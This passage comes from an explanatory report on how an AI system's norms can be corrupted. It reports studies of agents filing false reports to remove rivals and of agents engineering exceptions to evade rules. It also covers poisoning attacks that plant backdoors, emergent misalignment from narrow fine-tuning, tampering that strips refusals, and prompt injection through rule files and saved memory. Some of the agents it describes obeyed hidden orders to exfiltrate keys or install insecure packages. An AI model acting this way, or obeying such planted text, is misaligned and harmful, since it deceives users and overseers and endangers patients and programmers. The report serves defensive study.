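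At first, every report removed the agent it named. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents, but none of the good ones, wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting a rival to get rid of the competition. In the fishing environment, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was self-interest too, because a rival who overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone, so the bad agents benefited from reporting the real offenders.

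They then tried four less naive mechanisms. Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped, but a false reporter lost nothing and could try again in the next round. Removing every agent whose report failed the check deterred lies, but punished honest mistakes just as harshly. The other two mechanisms gave each agent a reputation, which determined how much its reports counted. The more robust of these, called EscRepVote, calculates the reputation as

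ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures weigh. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check. With k = 3, one failed report lowers the reputation to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 0.10. After that, the agent's reports have little effect unless others report the same target.

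EscRepVote increases the penalty with each failure because a fixed penalty would let an agent mix true and false reports indefinitely. If half of an agent's reports were false, its reputation would settle at 1/2 if a failure counted as much as a success, and at 1/4 if a failure counted three times as much. Under EscRepVote, its reputation keeps falling towards zero.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing the innocent. Removing agents at random would score 1. Across 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, removing every reported agent scored between 0.74 and 3.14, and did worse than chance in five. EscRepVote scored between 1.77 and 4.47 and ranked first or second in 11. Removing false reporters produced some of the best results, up to 6.83, but also the worst, 0.72. An operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would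 therefore do better with EscRepVote.

The simulations were simple, though. Agents were either good or bad, and a language model judged what counted as a violation. Ye and Steinhardt also didn't test an adversary who attacks the model that checks the reports.

In a system like GRACE, false reports could lead to a change in the norms. A Moral Advisor who can't watch every session may depend on complaints. If somebody falsely complained that the assistant had betrayed patients' confidences for no good reason, the Advisor might decide to rank privacy above reporting. The attacker would get the same result as the intruder who reversed the priority, but this wouldn't be tampering as defined here, because the Advisor has the authority to make the change.

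### Exceptions that the agent creates

A norm can also fail without an attacker. In norm avoidance, the agent often creates the conditions for an exception to the norm and then uses that exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at the stop until it is late and then speeds. Similarly, some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out.

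Norms have exceptions for good reasons. If a road is completely blocked, a self-driving car with no other route may reasonably drive on the pavement. Alcaraz therefore holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. His agents learn by trial and error from rewards, and he gives them three aims in strict order of priority. They first minimise outright violations, then minimise departures from norms under exceptions they are responsible for, and only then maximise reward.

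Alcaraz tested this on six small cases, including the tram and the blocked road. An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly in one case, and an agent with the strict order did so in four. A version that also preferred a fully compliant route to its goal, where one existed, got five right. The last version also excused exceptions that arose while pursuing another legitimate goal, such as when a tram waits because the stop is crowded, and it got all six right. Alcaraz devised both the cases and the methods, and each case has only a handful of states, so it is unclear how well the methods would work in a real tram. He also notes that they don't cover agents that create exceptions for one another.

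The therapy assistant could avoid its reporting rule in a similar way. If its developers had rewarded it for keeping patients in conversation, it might learn to ask a patient in danger whether he would rather keep this between them. If he said yes, he would have expressed a wish for confidentiality, and reporting would become optional. The rules would be unchanged, the Guard would approve, and the transcript would look like respect for the patient's choice.

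### What each attack leaves behind

In most of these cases, the patient's family would see only that nobody called for help. An investigator could start by comparing the stored norms with an approved copy. This would expose a reversed priority, a deleted rule or a false definition, if the copy included priorities and definitions. It would also show a rule added by an impostor, but a record would attribute that rule to the Moral Advisor. The comparison would miss the other attacks, so the investigator would have to look at inputs, reports and behaviour over time. If a system learns its norms from people, a hostile teacher can also attack it by giving it false lessons.

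| Attack point | What changes | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Privacy outranks reporting | All the rules are present, but the assistant stays silent and the Guard blocks any emergency call |
| Reporting rule | The rule is missing | The same silence, until the Moral Advisor objects and the system adds the rule again |
| Definitions | "Harm" or "report" has a new meaning | The rules read as before, but the reporting rule rarely applies or the report goes to the wrong place |
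| Moral Advisor's channel | A new rule outranks reporting | What looks like an ordinary correction, followed by silence |
| Facts | The Moral Module receives a false account of the situation | Correct rules, and a decision that doesn't fit what the patient wrote |
| Guard | Nothing checks the proposed action | Normal behaviour until the agent proposes something impermissible |
| Material that a model reads (prompt injection) | The model takes planted text for an instruction | An odd action or conclusion soon after the model opens an outside source |
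| Conflict between norms | One norm seems weightier, or another seems not to apply | A cooperative answer that keeps one norm and breaks another |
| Reports of violations | The system punishes the wrong agents | Plenty of enforcement, while agents that kept the norms disappear |
| Exceptions (norm avoidance) | The agent brings about the facts that excuse it | No violations, but exceptions that occur suspiciously often |

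## How can norms that a system has learned be corrupted?

People can corrupt a system's learned norms by giving it false lessons. If the system learns from what people tell it, a few lies can be enough, although in one small experiment, built-in moral principles blocked every lie about forbidden acts. If the norms are in a language model's weights, the lessons are training examples, which an attacker can plant in the data beforehand or use to retrain the finished model. Protecting weights is harder, and none of the training methods researchers stress-tested in 2026 held up against a determined attacker with a copy of the model.

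### Norms learned from testimony

An early example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned what to say from the people who wrote to it. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and also announced that it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argued that removing the abuse from Tay's training data would not have solved the problem. There will always be more bad teachers, and a system that gets all its norms from people has no grounds for rejecting any of those norms.

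Olson and Forbus later built a system that does have such grounds. It stores each norm in a norm frame, a record with slots for the behaviour, the context in which the norm applies, the evaluation, and how common the behaviour is, though they ignore this last slot here. The evaluation is "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". In the norm against smoking indoors, for example, the behaviour is smoking, the context is being in someone's home, and the evaluation is "impermissible".

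People may disagree about the evaluation, so the system tallies the evidence for each answer using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Each report distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over the possible answers. Suppose the care robot learns this way, and a nurse tells it that withholding a due dose is impermissible. Her report might put a mass of 0.6 on "impermissible" and leave the other 0.4 unassigned, because she could be wrong and the answer could be any of the three.

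The system's belief in an answer is the mass that specifically supports it. The answer's plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, including the unassigned part. After the nurse's report, "impermissible" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. The system adopts an answer when the midpoint between its belief and plausibility reaches 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.8, so the robot needs more evidence before it adopts the nurse's norm.

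### How four lies outweigh an honest report

Now a hostile visitor tells the robot that withholding the dose is obligatory, also with a mass of 0.6. The robot pools the two reports with Dempster's rule, which multiplies each mass in one report by each mass in the other:

- Impermissible and obligatory: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These contradict each other, so the rule discards this product.
- Impermissible and unassigned: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which goes to "impermissible".
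- Unassigned and obligatory: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which goes to "obligatory".
- Unassigned and unassigned: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which stays unassigned.

The products that remain add up to 0.64. Dividing each by 0.64 makes them add up to 1 again, which gives 0.375 for "impermissible", 0.375 for "obligatory" and 0.25 unassigned, so the nurse's and the visitor's combined input favors neither label.

If the visitor keeps repeating the lie, the robot pools each new report with the previous result:

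| Hostile reports | Belief in "impermissible" | Belief in "obligatory" | Plausibility of "obligatory" | Midpoint for "obligatory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.677 | 0.806 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.854 | 0.912 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.951 |

At the fourth hostile report the midpoint passes 0.9, and the robot adopts the norm that it must withhold the medicine.

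Adding more honest teachers would give only limited protection. With these masses, which are invented, the liars need three more reports than the honest side, whether the honest side has made one report or a hundred. If a hundred conscientious staff at a nursing home each made one honest report, 103 lies would still be enough to corrupt the norm. The rule also treats every report as independent evidence, so one visitor who repeats himself counts as many people unless the designers keep track of who is speaking.

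Honest staff could restore the robot's norms the same way, by outnumbering the liars, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. A design can also restrict who may teach, as GRACE does with its Moral Advisor, although an impostor then needs only one well-timed correction.

### Moral axioms

Olson and Forbus give their system five moral axioms, which are norm frames that no testimony can change. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and being unfair. The fifth is an obligation to help.

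To apply such general principles, the system has to work out which acts they cover. It uses an ontology, a store of facts about which kinds of thing belong to which broader kinds, and a rule of inheritance. Under this rule, if an act is impermissible, so is every more specific version of it, in every more specific context.

To evaluate kicking a dog, for instance, the system sets up a hypothetical situation in which somebody kicks a dog and checks what follows. The ontology classifies a dog as an agent, and kicking an agent as a way of harming it. An axiom prohibits harming an agent, so kicking a dog is impermissible.

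Olson and Forbus call a conclusion of this kind knowledge, and knowledge overrides belief. The system consults the pooled testimony only if no axiom settles the question. If the robot's ontology includes the fact that withholding a needed medicine harms the patient, the robot would not adopt the hostile visitor's norm even if he repeated it four thousand times.

To test the defence, the researchers collected descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies of how children learn to tell morality from convention. Hitting people is a moral offence, while eating with one's fingers only breaks a convention. They then reversed every evaluation to create an "Inverted World", in which hitting people and eating with one's fingers are both obligatory. Two versions of the system, one with the axioms and one without, learned only from this inverted testimony.

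The version without axioms got all 34 moral cases wrong. It accepted stealing and killing because everybody had told it to. The version with axioms got 28 of the 34 right. It also learned 74 of the 75 inverted conventions, so the axioms hardly interfered with ordinary learning. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which the system did not accept as proper because the ontology linked talking back to harm.

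This test was severe in one respect, since the system had no honest teachers, but otherwise it was easy. Olson and Forbus added concepts to the ontology by hand when an axiom needed them, and where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. A robot in a nursing home would encounter acts that nobody had prepared it for.

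### Why obligations fail

The system correctly handled all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition, but only one of the seven that depended on the obligation to help. For example, it could not reject the lesson that you should not help an injured person.

Prohibitions pass from general acts to specific ones, whereas obligations pass only from specific acts to general ones. If harming people is forbidden, so is every particular way of harming them. Someone who must donate blood must thereby help others, but an obligation to help others doesn't require helping in every possible way, since nobody could do that. The system therefore can't infer any rule about sharing food or calling a doctor from the axiom "help others", so it relies on testimony for those acts.

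An attacker could exploit this by rephrasing his lie. The axiom against harm can stop him from teaching the care robot that withholding a dose is obligatory. But if he instead teaches it that giving the dose is impermissible, the most obvious axiom to counter him is the obligation to help, which doesn't block that lesson. The robot might then hold that both giving and withholding the dose are wrong, and the published design doesn't determine what it would do next.

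Olson and Forbus suggest two remedies, neither of which they had tested. Designers could write more specific obligations, such as donating once a year. Or the system could reason about what happens if it doesn't act, and might find that a failure to share hinders somebody's freedom. This would turn the missing obligation into a prohibition, and the system handles prohibitions well. For medicines, the system would check whether the patient comes to harm without the dose.

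### The next target

If testimony can't override the axioms, an attacker has a reason to tamper with the axioms themselves or the ontology that connects them to particular acts. The ontology is probably easier to corrupt, because it is large and has to grow as the system learns about the world, whereas a person could check the five axioms in a minute. Olson and Forbus plan to have the system learn much of this common-sense knowledge, which would give attackers another way to teach it falsehoods.

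If someone deleted the fact that a dog is an agent, the axiom against harm would be unchanged but would no longer protect dogs. Adding a fact could do as much damage. Many medicines have side effects, so an attacker could add to the care robot's knowledge the partly true claim that giving a dose harms the patient. Giving medicine would then become impermissible by inheritance. Because the robot would treat the claim as knowledge, the priority that protects it from liars would also prevent any number of nurses from correcting the mistake.

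Norms can also contradict each other without an attacker. Olson and Forbus discuss a surgeon who is obliged to cure a patient and must cut him to do so, which the axiom against harm forbids. They welcome such contradictions as signs of real moral dilemmas, which the system might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. However, someone could also falsify the facts on which that comparison would depend.

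A later experiment with a different kind of system also suggests that facts can be a weaker point than norms. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) tested a text classifier that labelled the actions in short stories as moral or immoral with 99.8% accuracy. Attaching a misleading norm to the stories reduced its accuracy only to 98.8%. Accuracy fell to as low as 51% when a few words of the description were changed to reverse the correct label, because the classifier often missed the significance of the change.

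Olson himself raised a more basic objection to axioms. A system that obeys its axioms because its designers wrote them is still relying on someone's word, and has only given the designers a higher status than its other teachers. He replied that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society, but he took the objection seriously. It also matters for security, because anyone who can edit the axioms gets the designers' status.

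### Norms in a model's weights

Olson also considered training a statistical model on carefully chosen ethical examples and then letting it keep learning in the world. He rejected the idea because later lessons could override the earlier ones. He pointed out that putting a person through millions of hostile examples would take years or even lifetimes, but doing it to a machine is easy.

Attackers can corrupt a language model's norms by tampering with its training data. Developers first pretrain the model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many also use preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with the better one marked. At each step, training adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. An attacker who adds harmful answers to the examples, or reverses the marks on some of the pairs, is using the same process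 that gave the model its norms.

What an attacker can do depends on his access to the training data. Anyone who publishes on the web may end up supplying pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one typical training set. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples can influence the system more directly, though researchers know less about how practical it would be to infiltrate them.

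Customers of a fine-tuning service choose their own training examples. The provider can inspect the data and test the fine-tuned model, but these checks are imperfect. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmful training data got past the provider's moderation.

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it on their own computers as often as they like, without having to get past anyone's checks. This is true whether they downloaded an open model or stole a closed one.

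Hossain and colleagues use the word "tampering" for all such modifications, including accidental ones. Specification tampering is narrower because the change must be unauthorised. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from his own copy of an open model often has permission to modify it, so he is more like the manager of the nursing home than the outsider. It would be specification tampering if he secretly replaced the copy a clinic relies on with his modified one.

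### How much poison is enough?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their percentage. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more of it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text.

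The documents gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked for every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

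Souly and colleagues also used poisoned fine-tuning data to corrupt a norm, rather than just to make a model produce gibberish. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. As with narrowing the context of the medicine rule, the prohibition remains but has a secret exception. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models almost always refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the exception.

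Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, which gives some hope that fine-tuning might remove it.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) showed that it can. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run an attacker's program whenever it encountered the trigger, which amounts to a forged prescription.

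The backdoor worked more often in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, it succeeded on 10.5% even at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. When the trigger was absent, the agents almost never ran the program, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. A signature on the finished weights wouldn't have helped, since the developer would have signed the poisoned model.

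The attack also took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents. When they used only 2,500, with the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program on 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. It is therefore unclear how few documents would plant a forged norm in a fully trained commercial model. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but 4 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards, and they could not afford to test this.

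### How far does narrow fine-tuning spread?

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on one kind of bad behaviour may change much more than they intended. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Ye and Steinhardt used it to make some of their bad agents.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. This suggests that the model had learned something about the intention behind the code, though researchers still disagree about the explanation.

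The most systematic measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

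where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model was deceptive in half of the test cases before and three quarters afterwards, Δ would be 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

These are the two most affected models and the two least affected, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
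|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good answers to the same prompts, the change was close to zero, so the bad answers were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. Larger models were not clearly safer or more vulnerable. Fine-tuning on bad answers increased deception in every model, although it was already common, with rates between 0.46 and 0.70 beforehand.

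The figures at both ends of the table should be treated with some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's apparent immunity may have come from its unusual design, which meant that the fine-tuning method left part of the network unchanged in most layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and relied on language models to grade the answers.

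Their results suggest that a quick check of a fine-tuned model can miss harmful changes. Many researchers use the eight questions from the original experiment and report a single score. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on that test, even though discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A provider could therefore judge a customer's model safe after it had become noticeably more deceptive.

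Auditors may be able to predict where the damage will appear and use those predictions to choose what to test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

### Prevention and repair by the provider

A company that runs a fine-tuning service controls the training process, so it can intervene while the customer's data are changing the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes one such intervention. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that bad training data from four unrelated fields had in common, and suppressing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%.

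The researchers' method depends on controlling the training, so it doesn't protect against someone who trains their own copy of the model. That person could also add the pattern to a model without fine-tuning it. When the researchers did this in the same experiment, up to 45.4% of the model's answers became misaligned.

Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to repair Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised its misaligned rate from 0.0 to 40.7. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was answering. This restored honesty much better than the other norms. The model scored higher than the original on a test of honesty, but its misaligned rate fell only to 24.2 with one version of the method and 20.8 with the other.

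A provider could also easily conclude, wrongly, that a repair had restored a model's norms. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others in which some interventions hid emergent misalignment without removing it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the context resembled their bad training.

### Tamper-resistant training

The developer of an open model can't supervise what people do with it after release, so any protection has to be in the weights already. Several groups have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily remove their refusals. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to withstand it.

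Hossain and colleagues tested how well this works by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. They tried many settings for each attack, as a real attacker would, and scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an incompetent model is little use to an attacker.

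All 21 models failed. Each model's worst-case score was above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

A defence called TAR limited the damage most, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. However, it also reduced the model's score for knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked the model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, independent testers could confirm several hundred at most.

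The defences did better against a weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences may have some value for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit how long a customer trains and remove most of the harmful examples. They mostly just add work for an attacker who has his own copy of the weights.

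Ordinary customers can also weaken a model's norms by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, though the effect was much smaller than that of a deliberate attack. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without checking how it responds to them.

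### Filtering the training data

Filtering could stop poisoned documents before they reach the model, but this is difficult because an attack needs so few of them. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker has planted 25,000, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document, and they point out that their poisoned documents could look like ordinary prose. However, they did not test how many a filter would catch. Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out.

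Developers can also filter out dangerous knowledge, so that a model never learns, for example, how to make a particular weapon. Someone who later removed the model's refusals would get little dangerous knowledge from it. Hossain and colleagues call such safeguards "ignorance-based" and did not test them, so the failures they found are not evidence against this approach.

Keeping specialised knowledge from a system protects against the misuse of that knowledge, but many norms govern things the system has to know about to do its job. A care robot that gives medicines has to know which resident needs which dose and when, and it could withhold them without knowing anything more.

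## What happens when the norms are text that a language model reads?

If an AI agent's norms are text, anyone who can edit the text can give the agent new orders without changing its weights. In controlled tests from 2026, agents followed planted orders anywhere from never to every time, depending on the model, the order and the wording. But an altered file or a false memory persists into the next session, so an order the agent ignores at first may succeed later without further work by the attacker.

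### How an agent gets its standing orders

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. At the start of each session, the software around it assembles a text for it to read. Apart from what training has put into its weights, the model knows its orders only from that text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, describe the input of a programming agent as

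X = ⟨s, q, r, C⟩

where s is the system prompt, q is the user's request, r is the instruction file and C is any other material, such as the project's existing code. The user writes a new q each time, and C changes with the job. The system prompt and the instruction file stay the same until somebody edits them.

The instruction file is normally in the project's own folder. It is called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. The software loads this file automatically. The file may also refer to other files, such as a list of the user's preferences. The agent reads those only if it decides to follow the reference (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, *Bad Memory*, 2026).

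Some agents have several such files. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email and payment accounts. It has separate files for its character and values, its operating rules, its owner's profile and what it has learned. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software loads all of these files at the start of every session and that the agent rewrites them as it learns.

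Chat assistants often have a saved memory instead. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe it with two equations. If M is the store of memories and U is what the assistant reads in one session, the store afterwards is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where W is the process that decides what to save. In a later session with new input U′, the assistant's reply is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

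where R picks out the memories that seem relevant and G is the language model.

The equations show why tampering outlasts an ordinary prompt injection. An instruction planted in a web page is part of U, so it disappears when the session ends, and the attacker has to get the model to open the page again to repeat the attack. But if the page causes W to save a false entry in M′, R can retrieve it in any later session. Gadgil and colleagues compare this to attacks on websites, where some malicious code affects only the visit in which it arrives, while other code stays on the site and affects later visitors.

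Planting a false memory in an agent is specification tampering when the memory acts as a standing instruction, such as "The owner wants exported files sent to this address." A false memory such as "The owner issues refunds every week" only misstates a fact. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice, because an agent may take its owner's habits as evidence of what it is allowed to do.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes the instruction file as context, not enforced configuration. The model usually follows the rules in the file, but nothing forces it to. Even a file that nobody has tampered with can have unintended effects. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four programming agents with and without a rules file. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points,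 but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex passed every test with a neutral file, so the presence of a file alone didn't cause the drop.

### Orders that reviewers could not see

A good instruction file takes time to write, so programmers often download one that somebody else has published. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Karliner's employer, Pillar Security, named the technique the "Rules File Backdoor".

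Pillar's researchers made a file that appeared to contain ordinary advice about web pages. It also contained instructions in characters that are invisible on a screen but that a language model can read. They then asked two popular programming assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, for a simple web page. Both added a script from an outside site and did not mention it. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text described the script as a security measure required by company policy and included an order not to mention it.

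A careful reviewer would probably have approved the file, because the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers check proposed changes. The file would then have affected the work of everyone on the project and anyone who copied the project to start their own.

Neither company accepted that its product was at fault. Pillar contacted Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and repeated this two days later, after Pillar sent more details. Pillar contacted GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text.

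Pillar sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about this kind of attack. Karliner's statement that the technique could affect millions of people is speculation. He doesn't say how many trials he ran, and he reports no victims. The core finding is still credible, because the demonstration is simple and GitHub changed its website afterwards. But GitHub's warning helps only against invisible text, and researchers have since tested planted instructions that anyone could read.

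### How often agents obey an altered file

Wang, Jiang and colleagues found some of the highest rates. They added to harmless instruction files a passage meant to make an agent replace a well-known software package with the attacker's imitation. A user who ran the resulting program would also run the attacker's code, though in the experiment the imitation packages only printed a message.

Across five packages and five models, the agents used the imitation in 79% of tasks, and the finished program ran it successfully in 68%. The researchers had refined the passages used in these tests on a practice copy of the same agent. With a simple handwritten passage, the figures were only 15% and 11%, so testing an agent with a crude attack can make it look much safer than it is.

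The refined passages also worked on agents that the researchers had not practised on. Cursor used the imitation in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package and the model. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most resistant and used it in 31% to 59% of tasks. All the agents ran without asking a person to confirm their actions, which probably raised the rates.

For one package, the researchers read Claude Code's work on all 87 tasks. The attack succeeded in 27 of them. In 22 of those, the agent cited the planted rule and followed it, and in three it recognised the rule as an attack but followed it anyway. Among the 60 failures, the agent refused out of suspicion in 16 and ignored the rule in 11. In the other 33, it tried to use the imitation, found that it wasn't installed and went back to the real package. Adding those 33 to the 27 successes, Claude Code used or tried to use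 the attacker's package in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%, although the attack's success rate was only 31%.

More capable models were generally easier to redirect. The smallest model that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested, with 7 billion parameters, used the imitation in 23% to 50% of tasks, while one with 235 billion used it in at least 89%. The researchers think this is because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully. One exception was GPT-5.5, which used one of the imitation packages in only 39% of tasks.

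Most of these tasks asked for a new program in a single file. When the agents had to change large existing projects, the attack's success rate fell to 19%. The researchers suggest that the planted passage has less influence when the model has much more code to read. Professional programmers mostly work on existing projects, so this figure may be closer to their risk, although it comes from only 43 tasks.

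### Which orders a model refuses

Gadgil and colleagues tested whether agents would obey different kinds of planted order. One order was to put code into new programs that would expose the user's private login key. Another was to install an old version of a package with known security flaws, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The researchers ran two models in Claude Code and two in Codex, with ten trials for each combination. The table shows how often each model obeyed:

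| Model | Expose the key | Install the old package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key. An order to expose a key is easy to recognise as hostile, because hardly any honest user would give it. But projects often need a particular version of a package, and both models usually installed the old version. Opus noticed the security flaws and refused in one trial out of ten. Better models may not solve this problem completely, because a legitimate owner could have written the same line.

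The 0% for GPT-5.2 is misleading. The model accepted the order to install the package but left the installation to the user. It also moved the order to AGENTS.md, the file with the most authority, where the order would load automatically in every later session.

Ten trials are also too few to measure rates precisely. Haiku exposed the key in 80% of trials in this test but in 60% when the researchers repeated the same first session as part of a longer experiment. The planted orders were in different files, so we can't tell from the columns which kind of order is most dangerous in general.

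The longer experiment tested whether a planted order would stay in the file. The agent did a task that could trigger the order, then an unrelated task, then another that could trigger it. Opus never exposed the key, but it left the order in the file in all ten runs. In the credit card test, it warned the user about the suspicious rule and asked whether to delete it, and the rule remained in nine runs out of ten. GPT-5.2 deleted the order about the key every time and GPT-5.5 did so eight times out of ten, and both wrote their own security rules to replace it.

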